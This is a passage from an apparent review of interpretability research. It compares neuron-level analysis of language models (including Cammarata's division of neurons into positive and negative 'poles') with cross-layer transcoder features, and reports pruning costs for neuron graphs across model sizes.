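Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), goes further and argues that neurons are a network's natural building blocks. Cammarata divides each neuron into two "poles", the positive and negative sides of its activation, and estimates that in Qwen3-32B roughly 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related ones. A neuron's two poles push the residual stream in opposite directions, so a count of connections should treat them as separate nodes. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and defines a single job.

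These findings seem to conflict with those of Ameisen and colleagues, whose features were much easier to interpret than neurons. The models and methods differ, and a neuron's output can reveal a consistent role that is hard to see from the inputs that activate it. No one has yet reported whether hubs in a CLT graph correspond to well-connected neurons.

Neuron graphs have drawbacks of their own. In many recent models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, so the incoming effects don't add up as they do for a transcoder feature. The graphs also start larger. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in each layer of a Qwen model and left one always-active component untouched. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%. By comparison, Haiku's largest CLT has about 235 active features per token across all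 layers combined, but it leaves a large reconstruction error.

The difference may grow with the size of the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Neuron graphs of large models will therefore need heavier pruning to be readable, and a neuron's connections should be measured before pruning.
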